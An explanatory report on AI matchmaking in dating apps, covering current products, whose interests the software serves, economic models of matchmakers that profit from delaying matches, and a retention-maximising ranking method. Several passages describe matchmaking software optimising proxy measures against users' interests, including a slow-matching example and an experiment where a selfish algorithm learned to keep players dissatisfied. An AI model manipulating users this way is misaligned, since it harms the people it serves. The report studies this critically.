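# Whose interests AI matchmakers serve when they introduce people for friendship and romance

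## What does an AI matchmaker do, and for whom?

An AI matchmaker is software that selects or arranges introductions between strangers, usually for romance and sometimes for friendship. It may only set the order in which profiles appear on a phone, or it may interview someone by voice, pick one person for them to meet and book the restaurant. Companies run most of this software and earn their money from the people it introduces.

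For years, the standard tool on dating apps was the swipe. ABC7's *Dating app Bumble is ending swipe feature, introduces AI assistant for matchmaking* (2026) explains that a user swipes right on a profile to show interest and left to pass. Two people match when they both swipe right on each other, even if they never exchange a word.

Many people have tired of dating apps. They deleted 65% of the dating apps they downloaded in 2024 within a month, and 69% of those they downloaded in 2025, according to figures from the analytics firm AppsFlyer cited in PYMNTS's *Bumble Replaces the Swipe With an AI Matchmaker*. Worldwide revenue from dating apps fell in 2025 for the first time, according to Marketplace's *Dating apps are refocusing in hopes of regaining users* (2026). Bumble, which went public in 2021 at a valuation of around $14 billion, agreed in autumn 2026 to a sale for $1.3 billion, Fullerton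 (2026) reports in *Dating Appdates (Nov 2026)*. In Axios' *Bumble plans a reset to lure Gen Z back* (2026), Whitney Wolfe Herd, Bumble's founder and chief executive, said of its users, "They feel like the swipe has degraded their love lives." The companies have responded by having software do more of the choosing for users, so it matters what criteria the software uses.

### The steps of an introduction

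In this report, the user is the person the matchmaker is currently choosing for, and the candidate is someone it may introduce to the user. Almost every candidate is also a user, and the roles reverse when the matchmaker chooses for the candidate.

An AI matchmaker starts by gathering data about its users. The oldest source is the profile, which people write about themselves and sometimes falsify. Maia Haworth, a 27-year-old in Chicago, told Marketplace about a man she met through the app Hinge who was shorter than he had said and had no job, though his profile listed one. *Dating Appdates (Aug '26)* (Fullerton, 2026) reports that since July 2026, Hinge users have been able to send friends and family a link for adding text, photos, voice notes or videos to their profiles. The user reviews every submission and shows at most three at a time, and so can leave out unflattering ones.

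A second source is behaviour, which includes whom a person accepts, whom they ignore and whose messages they answer. *Tinder’s Biggest Update in Years Lets AI Curate Dating Matches* (Ticong, 2026) describes how Tinder combines this activity with profile information, answers to a one-time set of questions and, for users who opt in, signs from the photos stored on their phone. The photo scan runs on the device. It looks for recurring themes such as travel or fitness and turns them into a short description of the user's "vibe", according to Global Dating Insights' *Tinder’s New AI Features Scan Camera Rolls for “Vibe” Insights*.

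The newest source of information about users is the voice interview. At Known, a San Francisco startup, an AI voice calls each new user and talks with them for about 30 minutes, first about work and hobbies, then about past relationships, religious views and the kind of person they hope to meet. The software analyses hesitations, intonation and laughter as well as words, according to *AI Dating App* (Song, 2026). Joey AI, a Californian service, has no app and starts with a phone call. When a reporter called it for Axios' *AI wants to be your wingman*, the voice asked how important politics was in her relationships, what time she had woken up and how often she had talked with her family that week. People will say things in these conversations that they would not type into a profile, and the company holds that information.

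The matchmaker next estimates the probability that each person in a new pair will accept the other, usually with a statistical model fitted to past decisions. It needs estimates in both directions because dating is a case of *two-sided matching*, in which both people must accept. A film service only has to predict what the viewer will like.

The chance of a match is *p* × *q*, where *p* is the probability that the user accepts the candidate and *q* is the probability that the candidate then accepts the user. Suppose a user would accept Alex with probability 0.6, but Alex would accept the user with probability only 0.05. Their chance of a match is 3%. If the same user would accept Sam with probability 0.3, and Sam would accept in return with probability 0.4, their chance is 12%. Sorting candidates by the user's taste puts Alex first, while sorting by the chance of a match puts Sam first. Neither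 order is plainly right, since somebody might prefer a small chance with Alex to a better one with Sam. These probabilities also only cover acceptance, and predicting how two people will get on after they meet is much harder.

To decide whom to introduce, the software needs an objective as well as probabilities. The objective is a quantity to maximize. The software also needs a way to handle many users having the same best candidate. If Alex is the most attractive candidate for 500 users and the software shows Alex to all of them, Alex will read a few profiles and most of the 500 will wait for a reply that never comes. So a sensible matchmaker spreads its introductions, which means it chooses for each user partly with other users' interests in mind, and some users get their second or tenth best candidate.

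Then the software has to present its choice. On a swipe app the photo does most of the talking. Wavelength, an Indian app, reverses this: an AI voice pitches the candidate before the user sees any pictures, as Fullerton notes. Known sends a written summary of why the two might be compatible. How the introduction looks affects whether people say yes to it. Erica Solberg, a 32-year-old in San Diego, thought she might have rejected the first man Known proposed had she seen him on Hinge, although the two turned out to have a lot in common, Song reports. (Nothing came of it after the first meeting.)

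Users used to arrange their own meetings through a chat that could fade at any point. Known sets the time, chooses the restaurant and makes the reservation, and it opens direct messages only on the morning of the date. Amata, a New York company, also plans the details, and it temporarily blocks anyone who cancels two dates in a row.

Finally, the software learns from what users do next. Tinder has a Learning Mode that keeps adjusting recommendations to the way a person uses the app, and a page where users can see which inferences shape their recommendations and delete any they dislike. A company can record a swipe or a message at once and a booked date within days, but it finds out whether two people were happy together a year later only if somebody tells it. Companies therefore rely on *proxy measures*, which are easy to count and stand in for the outcome that matters. Solberg's second introduction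 through Known led to four hours of conversation and another date. If the couple arranged that second date by text message, the company's records could look the same as if they had never wanted to meet again.

### What is on offer in late 2026

The products differ mainly in how much of the choosing they leave to the user.

The ranked feed leaves the most choice to the user. The software orders a long list of profiles, and the user accepts or rejects them one by one, sometimes dozens in a sitting. Tinder is the classic example, as was Bumble until it announced in May 2026 that it would remove the swipe. Such apps are generally free to join and make their money on subscriptions and extras, most of which cost between $15 and $50, according to Marketplace. Match Group (2025), which owns Tinder and Hinge, reported 14.5 million paying users in the third quarter of 2025 and monthly revenue of $20.58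 per paying user. Most people on these apps pay nothing. At Grindr, an app for gay men and other LGBTQ people, subscribers make up less than a tenth of users and bring in more than 80% of revenue.

A small curated selection leaves users fewer profiles to sort through. Tinder offers this through Chemistry, which Match Group tested in Australia and New Zealand and extended to the United States and Canada on 12 March 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Tinder's Answer to Dating App Burnout*. Global Dating Insights quotes Spencer Rascoff, who runs both Match Group and Tinder, describing it to investors as a way to get "just a single drop or two" instead of many profiles. A "drop" is a recommended person, though Match Group itself wrote of a few profiles a day. Chemistry is part of the Tinder app, so it apparently makes money through Tinder's ordinary subscriptions and extras.

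Grindr charges separately, and much more, for its Edge tier, which evaluates how compatible profiles are and recommends dates. Edge costs $120 a month, and Grindr's chief executive, George Arison, compares it to a concierge.

A user who dislikes the software's choices can scroll past them in a feed, but not when it offers only one or two candidates a day. The people it leaves out are then effectively absent from the platform.

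Conversational matchmakers most closely resemble human matchmakers, and the two whose prices are public charge per date. Known charges $15 when people agree to a date. Amata users who accept a proposed pairing buy a $20 "date token", and a spokesperson told Axios that the company coordinates some 2,000 first dates a month. If both people on every date buy a token, Amata takes in $80,000 a month, while Match Group's figures work out at roughly $300 million a month. The novelty is in what the money buys. About $20 pays for one date at Amata, or for a month of access to Match Group's apps, with or without a date.

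A fee per date also gives the user a clear moment to refuse. South China Morning Post's *No more swiping?* (2026) describes Marie Lansley, a 36-year-old in San Francisco who talked to Known's AI voice for roughly 15 minutes and waited weeks for a candidate. He was not her type, and she was not keen on paying $15 to find out more.

Bumble's Bee belongs in the same group by design, but it is less clear that it does in practice. On 11 March 2026, Bumble presented it to investors as a personal matchmaker that would learn each user's values, relationship goals and communication style through private text or voice chats. When Bee identified two people as compatible, the app would notify both with a summary of the reasons and leave the conversation and the date to them. The Next Web (2026) reported that Bee was still in internal testing at that point. In May, Wolfe Herd described to Axios a more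 limited assistant that helps people create and improve their profiles. In November, Fullerton's example of Bumble's recently launched AI features was also help with profiles. It is therefore safest to treat the matchmaking as a plan. Bumble has relied on subscribers for its income, and it is unclear how it would charge for Bee's introductions.

Overtone is at an even earlier stage. Hinge's founder, Justin McLeod, developed it inside Hinge and left at the end of 2025 to run it independently. He promises voice-led, "highly curated introductions" and no profiles or feeds. In August 2026 Overtone had a waiting list, $18 million in seed funding and plans to launch in a few places later that year. Fullerton found little solid detail and gives no price. *Hinge's founder and CEO is stepping down* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that Match Group planned to take a "substantial ownership position"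 and that Rascoff was to sit on the board. Match Group, which makes its money from swipe apps, thus has a stake in a service that McLeod says will do away with them.

The last kind of product would take over part of the courtship as well. Wolfe Herd suggested in 2024 that single people might have AI stand-ins that go on dates with other people's AIs. BusinessGhana's *Hinge CEO steps down to launch Overtone an AI dating app* calls the idea somewhat infamous. McLeod instead told Fortune (2025) that AI would act more like a coach or matchmaker than a stand-in avatar. Milder versions already exist, such as the Hinge feature that suggests how to open a conversation. An agent that speaks in a user's name also raises the question of how much the other person knows about it.

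### Whose matchmaker is it?

An alignment problem arises when someone gives an agent a task and the agent works towards a different goal from the one that person wanted. The agent's *principal* is the party it should act for. The agent can be a person, such as an estate agent who wants a quick sale, or software. In software, the mismatch often comes from a proxy measure. Engineers cannot write "a good relationship" into a program, so they use something countable instead, and the program optimizes for that even when it doesn't lead to a good relationship.

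It is also not obvious who a matchmaker's principal is. The user has made a request, which may or may not serve their wellbeing. The candidate stands to lose an evening and perhaps $15, and takes some risk in meeting a stranger. The company wrote the matchmaker's objective and answers to its investors. (Some operators are not companies. Tokyo's government runs a dating app that had led to 285 marriages by August 2026, according to Fullerton.) People outside the platform have a stake too. Some will live with the results, such as a user's children or a candidate's undisclosed spouse. Others never joined but have had information about them collected, such as the former partners whom users describe in Known's interviews and the friends who appear in photos on a Tinder user's phone.

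An invented case shows how much these interests can differ. Nora is 34 and pays $30 a month for an AI matchmaker. She has told it she wants a man who lives within five miles, is over six feet tall, has a degree, doesn't smoke and likes climbing. The software has three candidates for her this week, and all three would be willing to meet her.

Suppose the company knows from experience how long people like Nora keep paying. If an introduction turns into a lasting relationship, she cancels after one more month. If it leads to some enjoyable dates and then fizzles out, she feels that the service nearly worked and stays for nine. If nothing comes of it, she gives up after four. The expected number of further months is the sum of these figures, each multiplied by its probability. For Ben that is 0.04 × 1 + 0.60 × 9 + 0.36 × 4, or about 6.9 months.

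| | Ben | Idris | Tomas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora's requests met, out of five | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Chance of a good relationship after a year | 4% | 7% | 15% |
| Chance of enjoyable dates that fizzle out | 60% | 25% | 25% |
| Chance that nothing comes of it | 36% | 68% | 60% |
| Expected further months of subscription | 6.9 | 5.0 | 4.8 |

A matchmaker designed to maximise subscription months introduces Ben. One that follows Nora's request introduces Idris, and one designed to produce a good relationship a year from now introduces Tomas, who is short and smokes. None of this requires bad intent. The engineers may have programmed the software only to keep users subscribed, and never thought about men like Ben.

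The company prefers Ben to Tomas because it expects about $62 more in subscription fees from that match, but this preference depends entirely on the assumptions. If each lasting couple also brought in more than about $570 of new business by word of mouth, Tomas would become the most profitable choice. Whether real matchmakers earn more when their users stay single is an empirical question, and the answer may vary by firm.

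The case for Tomas is also weaker than it looks in the table. No existing software could reliably tell 7% from 15%, and Nora did not ask for him. Sending him anyway assumes that the matchmaker can judge what suits her better than she can. "Still together and content after a year" is itself a proxy measure. It counts a relationship that sours in the third year as a success, and one that Nora was glad to have had for ten months as a failure.

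So far this section has considered Tomas only as a possible match for Nora. Suppose he has time for one introduction this week, and another user, Lena, would have a 22% chance of a good relationship with him and a 12% chance with the next best man. If Tomas meets Nora and Lena meets the other man, the two women's chances add up to 27%. If Tomas meets Lena and Nora meets Idris, they add up to 29%. The second arrangement is better for both Tomas and Lena, and the total is slightly higher. But Nora's own chance drops from 15% to 7%, and she will probably never know that the software considered Tomas for her.

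## Does a matchmaker earn more when its users stay single?

Nora's matchmaker earned most by introducing her to Ben. Those figures were made up, but many people believe real dating services work the same way. One reader complained in 2018 that some apps give paying users "just enough contact to keep your hopes alive", in a comment on *Do Dating Apps Really Want You to Find Love?*, an INSEAD Knowledge article by the marketing professors Yue Wu and V. Padmanabhan.

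Economists have built several models of this problem, with different results. In some, a profit-seeking matchmaker delays or spoils matches, while in another it sorts people as efficiently as a benevolent planner would. The models show what would have to be true for a matchmaker to earn more by keeping its users single, but they are not evidence of what any company does.

### What one subscriber is worth

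Take a service that costs $20 a month. Each month, a user finds a partner and leaves with probability *q*. A user who doesn't find one that month gives up and quits with probability *d*. The chance of leaving in a given month, for either reason, is *q* + (1 − *q*)*d*. If that chance never changes, the average stay in months is one divided by it, and the expected revenue from a user is

20 / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*d*).

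| Service | *q* | *d* | Expected revenue per user | Users who leave with a partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.10 | 0.10 | $105 | 53% |
| Fast | 0.20 | 0.10 | $71 | 71% |
| Fast, and few give up | 0.20 | 0.02 | $93 | 93% |

Doubling the monthly chance of a match costs the company about a third of its revenue per user. The last row has a lower *d* because people might be more patient with a service that visibly works. The lower *d* recovers much of the loss but can't recover all of it. Even if nobody ever gave up, users of a service with *q* = 0.20 would stay five months on average and pay $100, which is less than the original $105.

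The complaint looks right in this example, which holds the price fixed. Users of the fast service that few abandon pay $93 on average for a 93% chance of leaving with a partner, while users of the slow one pay $105 for a 53% chance. The better service is worth more to them, and a price of $22.74 a month would raise its revenue to $105 per user. Much of the difference between the models' results depends on whether the company can collect that extra $2.74 a month.

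### Faster search and better information

*Search, Matching, and Online Platforms* (Antler, Bird and Fershtman, 2024) models a monopoly matchmaker that cannot earn more by keeping its users single. People in the model differ only in taste, so nobody is more desirable than anybody else. Each person's taste is a point on a circle, and two people fit better the closer their points are. The company can tell whether two people are within a certain distance of each other, and it introduces only those who are. Within that distance, it cannot tell a good match from a great one.

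Two people who meet become a couple, leave the platform and gradually learn how well they suit each other. Once they know, they either stay together for good or separate and return. New users join for free, and anyone who comes back after a break-up pays a fee.

The company therefore earns fees only when couples break up. If a share *γ* of couples last, users have an average of 1/*γ* − 1 failed relationships before a lasting one, and pay the fee after each failure.

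The company could improve its service by helping people meet sooner. Someone in a so-so relationship then has less to lose by ending it, so people become pickier, fewer couples last and the company collects more fees. The company could also get better information about fit and introduce only people who are closer together on the circle. This also makes people pickier, because returning to the service becomes more attractive. But it makes couples better suited from the start, and Antler and colleagues prove that this effect is larger, so more couples last and profit falls.

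A hypothetical example shows the difference. Suppose a company introduces people within 20 units of each other, with distances evenly spread, and couples stay together if they are within 10. Half of all couples last, and if the company collects $30 for each couple that doesn't, the average user pays $30. If faster search leads people to stay only with partners within 8 units, 40% of couples last and the average payment rises to $45. If better information instead narrows introductions to people within 15 units, and users respond by staying only with partners within 9, 60% of couples last and the average payment falls to $20.

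Better information lowers the company's profit even if the company adjusts its fee. If users are patient enough, the most profitable fee falls when search gets faster or information improves, so users gain from both the better service and the lower price. Faster search also benefits the company, but better information does not, and Antler and colleagues conclude that a monopoly has no incentive to gather more of it, or even to use all that it has.

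This conclusion depends heavily on users joining for free. All users in the model start out with the same prospects, so a company that charged for joining could set the price close to what the whole search is worth to them. Better information would make the search worth more, and the company would probably profit from it. Free joining is a realistic assumption for most dating apps, though. The model also assumes a monopoly, which is less safe for the newest services. Known's half-hour voice interviews are an investment in information about fit, which a monopolist in this model would avoid, but Known is a startup trying to win users from larger companies.

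### Delay as a way of charging

Antler and colleagues let the company choose its fee and ask what it gains from better technology. Gieselmann's *(Mis-)Matchmaker* (2025) lets the company choose exactly who meets whom. People in this model agree on who is desirable, and economists call the more desirable ones high types and the others low types. The value of a match to each partner is the product of the two partners' types, so a desirable partner is worth more to someone who is also desirable. Traits that work this way are *complementary*, and they make the total value greatest when high types pair with high types and low types with low types. This pairing is called *assortative matching*, or sorting for short.

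In each round, the company charges every active user a fee or shows them advertising, then recommends one person to them. If both people accept, they leave for good. If either refuses, both can try again in the next round. The company is a monopoly and knows everyone's type.

Suppose that a match between two high types is worth $400 to each of them, a mixed match $200 to each and a match between two low types $100 to each. Three low types join for every high type. (To keep the sums simple, ignore the small chance in Gieselmann's model that people leave for outside reasons, such as meeting someone at work.)

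| How the company charges | Whom it introduces | Average rounds, high and low types | Revenue from one high and three low types |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 for high types, $100 for low types | Own type at once | 1 and 1 | $700 |
| $100 for everyone | Own type at once | 1 and 1 | $400 |
| $50 a round for everyone | A deliberate mixture | 4 and 2 | $500 |

When the company charges separate prices, it sorts everyone at once and collects the full value of the matches, so it has no reason to delay anyone.

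With a single price, the company cannot charge more than $100 for an immediate match without losing the low types. High types would pay more, and the company can make them do so by delaying their matches. It lowers the price to $50 a round and introduces high types to each other in only one round out of four. In the other three, they meet low types and turn them down. Another high type is worth $200 more to them than a low type, and they expect to pay another $200 to find one, so they are just willing to keep looking. Low types meet another low type every second round and pay $100 on average. The company now earns $500 instead of $400, but low types take two rounds on average to find a match and high types take four, when all of them could have been matched in one.

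In this example everyone still ends up with their own type, but later. With other proportions of high and low types, the company earns more if some high types settle for low types, so couples are also less well matched. Gieselmann proves that, with two types, a company that charges everyone the same fee never sorts people immediately if serving both types is profitable.

The scheme also needs data, because a company that knew nothing about its users could only introduce them at random. Gieselmann shows that random introductions are almost never the most profitable. Better data can make introductions worse, since a company that knows who is desirable can work out how many unsuitable people each user will put up with.

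Gieselmann suggests that a company might settle for one low price, even if separate high prices would earn more, because pricing every user individually is complicated and people are reluctant to pay large sums online. Apple also caps a single in-app purchase at $999.99, which may be far less than a life partner is worth to someone.

Advertising has a similar effect. Showing twice as many adverts in one sitting annoys people without doubling the income, so a company earns more by showing a few adverts in each of many sittings. That requires users to keep coming back. If they often leave for reasons unrelated to the service, the company has less to gain from prolonging their search.

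Overconfident users give the company a motive to delay matches even if it can charge each type a separate price. Suppose some low types believe they are high types. They reject other low types and are rejected by high types, so they pay every round until they leave unmatched. To keep them searching, the company has to lower the fee for high types, which reduces its revenue from users who really are high types. With the match values above and a 5% chance per round of leaving for outside reasons, this is profitable once about one low type in fifty is overconfident. Gieselmann connects this with anecdotal reports that fewer than a tenth of users account for a disproportionate share of dating apps' revenue. These reports are weak evidence, since heavy spenders may have many other reasons to spend.

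In this model, the same number of people join each round however badly the company treats its users. A real company that treated users badly would risk its reputation, so the model probably overstates how much delay can earn.

### When sorting people well earns the most

*Optimal Platforms for Search and Matching* (Wittbrodt, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In its model, a monopoly again serves high and low types with complementary traits, and it earns the most revenue when everyone on the platform meets only their own type. This holds even if users pay only while they are unmatched, the arrangement under which one would most expect the company to delay matches.

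The company in this model does not know who is a high type. It offers two plans, each with its own fee and its own mix of people to meet, and users pick one. Meetings happen at random times, and either person can refuse. Couples bargain over the value of their match and split the gain equally. Matches end at random, and both people then go back to searching.

The company's main difficulty is that high types might choose the cheap plan. To prevent this, it must charge less for the expensive plan than they would be willing to pay. Economists call the difference an *information rent*. Sellers often reduce this rent by making the cheap version worse. For example, an airline can charge more for business class if it makes economy seats less comfortable.

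This trick doesn't work with the mix of people on a plan. Every meeting involves two people, so if low types meet fewer of their own kind, they must meet more high types. High types want to meet other high types, so the change makes the cheap plan more tempting to them. The company does best to sort, because otherwise it would have to cut the price of the expensive plan further and the matches would be worth less in total.

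Wittbrodt proves that a company doesn't gain by keeping users unmatched, even if they pay only while searching. People won't pay more for a search than it is worth to them, and meetings that lead nowhere reduce that value by more than the company could gain from the delay. People are also more willing to accept a partner if doing so ends the fee.

However, the company may decide not to serve low types at all. If it offers them a cheap plan, it must pay an information rent to every high type, and the low types' fees don't always cover it. If half the population are high types, the company admits low types only if a match between two of them is worth at least about half to two-thirds as much as a mixed match. The threshold rises as partners become easier to find.

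Delay can also become profitable again when the company controls how often people meet as well as whom they meet. Slowing down the cheap plan makes it less attractive to high types without adding more high types to it, so the airline's trick works. Wittbrodt shows this for the case in which high and low types refuse each other. Both types still meet only their own, but high types get introductions as fast as the technology allows, while low types may have to wait longer than necessary.

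Wittbrodt's guarantee also requires low types to be willing to accept each other instead of holding out for a high type. The condition is

*L* > 2*K*/(1 + *K*) × *M*,

where *L* is the value of a match between two low types, *M* is the value of a mixed match, and *K* measures how easy it is to find a partner compared with how long matches last. For people who care about the future almost as much as the present, *K* works out at (1 − *u*)/(2*u*), where *u* is the share of people who are single at any moment.

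In the dollar example, a match between two low types is worth half as much as a mixed one, so *K* must be less than one third. That means more than 60% of people must be single at any time. Impatience loosens the requirement, because people who badly want a partner now are less willing to wait. Even so, the requirement fits a market with slow searches and short relationships better than one in which most people end up in long marriages.

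If the condition fails, sorting may still be the most profitable choice, but this is no longer guaranteed. Wittbrodt gives examples in which it isn't. Low types who refuse each other stay single longer, so more of them are available when high types are looking. High types then spend less time alone, which can raise both total value and revenue.

### Why the two models disagree

Gieselmann and Wittbrodt make several different assumptions, and not all of the differences matter.

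| Assumption | Gieselmann | Wittbrodt |
|---|---|---|
| Traits are complementary | Yes | Yes |
| Company knows each user's type | Yes | No, users choose a plan |
| Fees can vary by type without a cap | Yes when sorting is best; no in the single-price example | Yes |
| Partners can bargain over the value of a match | No | Yes |
| Low types accept each other | Yes, in the example above | Yes, by assumption |
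| People return after a match | No | Yes, when it ends |

The freedom to set fees explains most of the disagreement between the two models. Complementary traits cannot explain it, since both models have them. When Gieselmann's company can charge each type as much as it likes, it sorts everyone at once, as Wittbrodt's does. It delays people when it must charge everyone the same, faces a cap on its fees or relies on advertising. Wittbrodt does not consider a cap or a single price for both types.

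In the dollar example, the company delays low types even though they accept each other. So although Wittbrodt's proof requires low types to accept each other, that alone is not enough to prevent delay.

The assumption that partners can bargain fits employment better than romance, because an employer and a worker can use the wage to make up for a difference in what they offer each other. Wittbrodt chose it with job search in mind and writes that the model extends easily to partners who can't bargain, but does not work out that version. So bargaining probably doesn't explain why the two results differ, though nobody has shown this.

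Most dating apps look more like Gieselmann's company when its pricing is restricted. Their fees are low, and people who buy the same tier generally pay the same price whether or not others find them desirable. Grindr's $120 Edge tier is closer to Wittbrodt's expensive plan, but its buyers may not be the most desirable users. Someone who gets few replies has a good reason to pay for help, while Wittbrodt's high types buy the expensive plan because they gain most from meeting each other.

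### What rivals change

All the companies discussed so far have been monopolies. *Matchmaker competition and technology provision* (Wu, Zhang and Padmanabhan, 2018) also considers matchmakers that compete. Its model includes network effects, so a service becomes more useful as more people join it.

Wu and colleagues find that more pricing power leads to worse matching when users value the service highly, while in Gieselmann's model the power to charge high fees leads to good matching. These findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of pricing power. In Wu and colleagues' model, a company that can charge more per month loses more when a subscriber leaves. In the $20 example, the fast service that few users abandon earns about $13 less per user than the slow one, and at $40 a month the gap would be about $25. Gieselmann's company can charge the full value of a partner in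 one payment, so it loses nothing when the user leaves.

Network effects give matchmakers another reason to keep users, since every couple that leaves shrinks the pool for everyone else. Competition has the opposite effect. Writing in INSEAD Knowledge, Wu and Padmanabhan explain that strong rivals keep profit margins low and push each company to improve its matching to win customers.

Competition works this way only if users are in a hurry. People who urgently want a partner will pay extra for a service that finds one quickly. Patient people tend to choose the cheaper service and accept slower results, and Wu and colleagues find that competing matchmakers then offer ineffective technology. A dating market where most users are patient may therefore have poor matching even if many services compete.

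The professors also report a case from outside dating. A senior executive at a recruitment firm told them that its technology was satisfying clients faster than the sales team could replace them, so the firm tried a less effective version. This is one anecdote about an unnamed company. Wu and Padmanabhan stress that they are not accusing matchmakers of deliberately providing poor service, and they point out that a firm that satisfied nobody would not survive for long.

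Abeliuk, Elbassioni and colleagues (2019), in *Price of Anarchy in Algorithmic Matching of Romantic Partners*, ask how much users could lose to a selfish matchmaker. The *price of anarchy* is the worst-case ratio of the total benefit users get from such a matchmaker to the most they could have got. A value of 1 would mean users lose nothing.

In this model, each user receives a match of quality *u*, between 0 and 1, and may then return for another. Users never return after a useless match or a perfect one, and are most likely to return after a middling one. If the probability of returning is *u*(1 − *u*), for example, it peaks at *u* = 0.5, so a company that wants as many returning users as possible aims for matches of that quality.

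For that example, Abeliuk and colleagues prove that users get at least 18% of the best possible total, however many users there are. They see this as good news because the guarantee doesn't weaken as a dating site grows. But the guarantee is modest, since users could still lose up to 82% of that total, though the actual loss may be much smaller.

In this model, competition makes it profitable to offer much better matches. Abeliuk and colleagues assume that people who want to date again may switch to a rival, that they are more likely to switch the worse their last match was, and that they rarely come back. If 10% of those who switched return in each period, and the formula for the chance of dating again stays the same, the most profitable match quality is about 0.7. If only 1% return, it is about 0.9, and it approaches 1 as the return rate approaches zero.

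This only helps users who see other apps as alternatives. Gieselmann cites evidence from Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues (2024) that users regard even Tinder and Bumble as almost independent services rather than substitutes. A dissatisfied user who leaves Tinder for Hinge is also still a customer of Match Group, which owns both.

Abeliuk and colleagues also ran an experiment in which slot machines stood in for partners. Participants played ten rounds. In each round they could keep their machine, ask for a different one, or stop and take six cents for every round left. Payouts varied between plays, so people needed several rounds to judge a machine, much as they need several dates to judge a partner. One algorithm assigned machines to maximise the players' total winnings. Another learned from their behaviour how to maximise requests for a new machine.

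Under the selfish algorithm, players asked for a new machine at least 50% more often. They also earned less than they would have with randomly assigned machines, and the fair algorithm paid up to twice as much. In the version where good machines were scarcest, the selfish algorithm's players earned on average exactly the six cents they would have received for not playing. The algorithm was not given that figure, but learned from the players' choices how little it could give them before they left.

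The groups were small, and a slot machine, unlike a potential date, cannot reject anyone, so the experiment is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in dating. But it does show that software trained only to increase repeat use can learn to keep people dissatisfied.

Dating apps also compete with ordinary life, because subscribers can still meet someone at a party. Aköz, Çelik and Doğan (2024) include this possibility in *Search in a Non-exclusive Online Matching Platform*, a preliminary paper about a monopoly platform that charges for time. They find that raising the price can sometimes attract more subscribers. Waiting becomes more expensive, so the most desirable users get less picky, which gives the people just below them a reason to join. They also show that revenue levels off as searching on the platform becomes almost effortless. They conjecture, but do not prove, that in some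 markets the company would therefore choose not to make searching as easy as it could.

### What a happy couple brings in

The most common defence of dating companies is that word of mouth rewards them for making good matches. Nearly everyone leaves a dating service eventually, and people who leave with a partner are much better advertising than people who leave fed up. Gieselmann's model and the one by Antler and colleagues exclude this benefit, because new users arrive at a constant rate in both.

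The $20 example can include it. Suppose that every user who leaves with a partner brings in *w* new paying users on average, and that these newcomers behave like everyone else and bring in others in turn. The expected revenue from a user, including everyone who joins because of them, is then

20 / (*q*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *q*)*d*).

The denominator is 0.10(1 − *w*) + 0.09 for the slow service and 0.20(1 − *w*) + 0.016 for the fast service that few abandon. The two are equal when *w* = 0.26, and each service then earns about $122 per user. If each person who leaves with a partner brings in more than 0.26 new subscribers on average, the fast service earns more.

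If each member of a couple has to bring in 0.26 new subscribers, every two couples have to bring in roughly one. At Grindr, less than a tenth of users pay. If newcomers there paid at the same rate, each couple would have to bring in more than five new users to meet that target.

The result also assumes that better matching makes people less likely to give up. If they quit as often as before, so that *d* stays at 0.10, the fast service catches up with the slow one only at *w* = 0.90, when word of mouth replaces almost every user who leaves with a partner.

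Word-of-mouth recommendations probably matter more to a startup such as Amata, which most single people have never heard of, than to Tinder. The benefit of a successful match is also harder to see than the cost. When a user finds a partner and cancels, the lost $20 shows up in the accounts the next month. A friend who joins because of that couple may not do so until a year later, and the company won't know why unless somebody asks.

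## What do dating companies optimise in practice?

Dating companies rarely publish what their software maximises, so outsiders rely on indirect evidence. Researchers have described one retention-maximising method in full and tested it on a dating platform's data. Match Group tells investors which figures it watches. Campaigners, former customers and a US regulator have made more serious accusations, some about features anyone can see and others about software only the company can inspect.

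### A ranking method that maximises retention

*Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (Kishimoto, Takehi and colleagues, 2026) treats retention as the ultimate goal of most platforms, especially those that sell subscriptions. Two of its seven authors work at the Japanese internet company CyberAgent. The paper proposes MRet, short for Matching for Retention, which chooses introductions so as to keep as many users as possible on the platform. Software that always recommends the likeliest matches sends most of them to people who are already popular, and those who get few matches tend to leave. MRet is meant to remedy this, but the paper reports results only from simulations, not from a live service.

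*Retention* is the share of users who stay from one period to the next. In the tests on real data, people who logged in during February 2025 counted as retained if they logged in again in March. The software uses such records to estimate a *retention curve* for each user, which gives the probability of staying after a given number of matches. On the Japanese dating platform that supplied the data, the first few matches made much more difference to retention than later ones.

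When a user comes online, MRet estimates how much each possible introduction would raise the chance that the user stays, and how much it would raise the chance that the candidate stays. Suppose the user has *m* matches so far, the candidate has *n*, and the chance that they match is *r*. The total gain from recommending the candidate is

[*f*(*m* + *r*) − *f*(*m*)] + [*g*(*n* + *r*) − *g*(*n*)],

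where *f* is the user's retention curve and *g* is the candidate's.

Kishimoto and colleagues illustrate this with one user and three candidates. Candidate A would gain the most from meeting the user, and the user would gain the most from meeting candidate B. MRet recommends candidate C, because the user's gain and the candidate's gain add up to 60% for C and 50% for each of the others.

The formula moves matches away from popular people, as an invented example shows. Suppose everyone has a 40% chance of staying with no matches, 60% with one and 70% with two. The chance rises evenly between those points and stops rising after ten matches. The app can show a user with one match either Dana, who has 20, or Robin, who has none. The user has a 50% chance of matching with Dana and a 30% chance with Robin. Recommending Dana raises the user's chance of staying by 5 percentage points and doesn't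 change Dana's. Recommending Robin raises the user's chance by 3 points and Robin's by 6. MRet recommends Robin, while software that maximises matches recommends Dana.

Most apps recommend several people at a time, and finding the best list takes too long because the value of each match depends on who else is on the list. MRet uses a shortcut that calculates the user's gain as if one candidate filled every place on the list, adds that candidate's own gain, and ranks everyone by the result. As long as each extra match adds less than the one before, this method never overstates the total gain. In a test with 20 people on each side, it retained almost exactly as many users as an exhaustive search.

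The first large simulation had 1,000 simulated users on each side. MRet kept more users than the match-maximising method did, although it produced only about 70% as many matches. Random recommendations produced the fewest matches but kept almost as many users as the match-maximising method.

For the second simulation, Kishimoto and colleagues took 1,000 men and 1,000 women from the Japanese platform and estimated the chance of a match for pairs who had never come across each other. They used another 60,000 records to build one retention curve for each of five groups of men and five groups of women. Simulated users came online 3,000 times and saw five recommendations each time. MRet again kept the most users. Maximising matches came second this time, ahead of random recommendations and a method that aims to spread exposure fairly. The fair-exposure method produced hardly any matches because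 matches were so rare in the real data.

These results assume that the retention curves describe cause and effect, which may not be true. People who are keen on an app probably spend more time on it, so they get more matches and also come back the next month. Giving extra matches to someone who has lost interest might not bring them back. The simulation could not detect this problem, because its users stayed or left exactly as the curves predicted.

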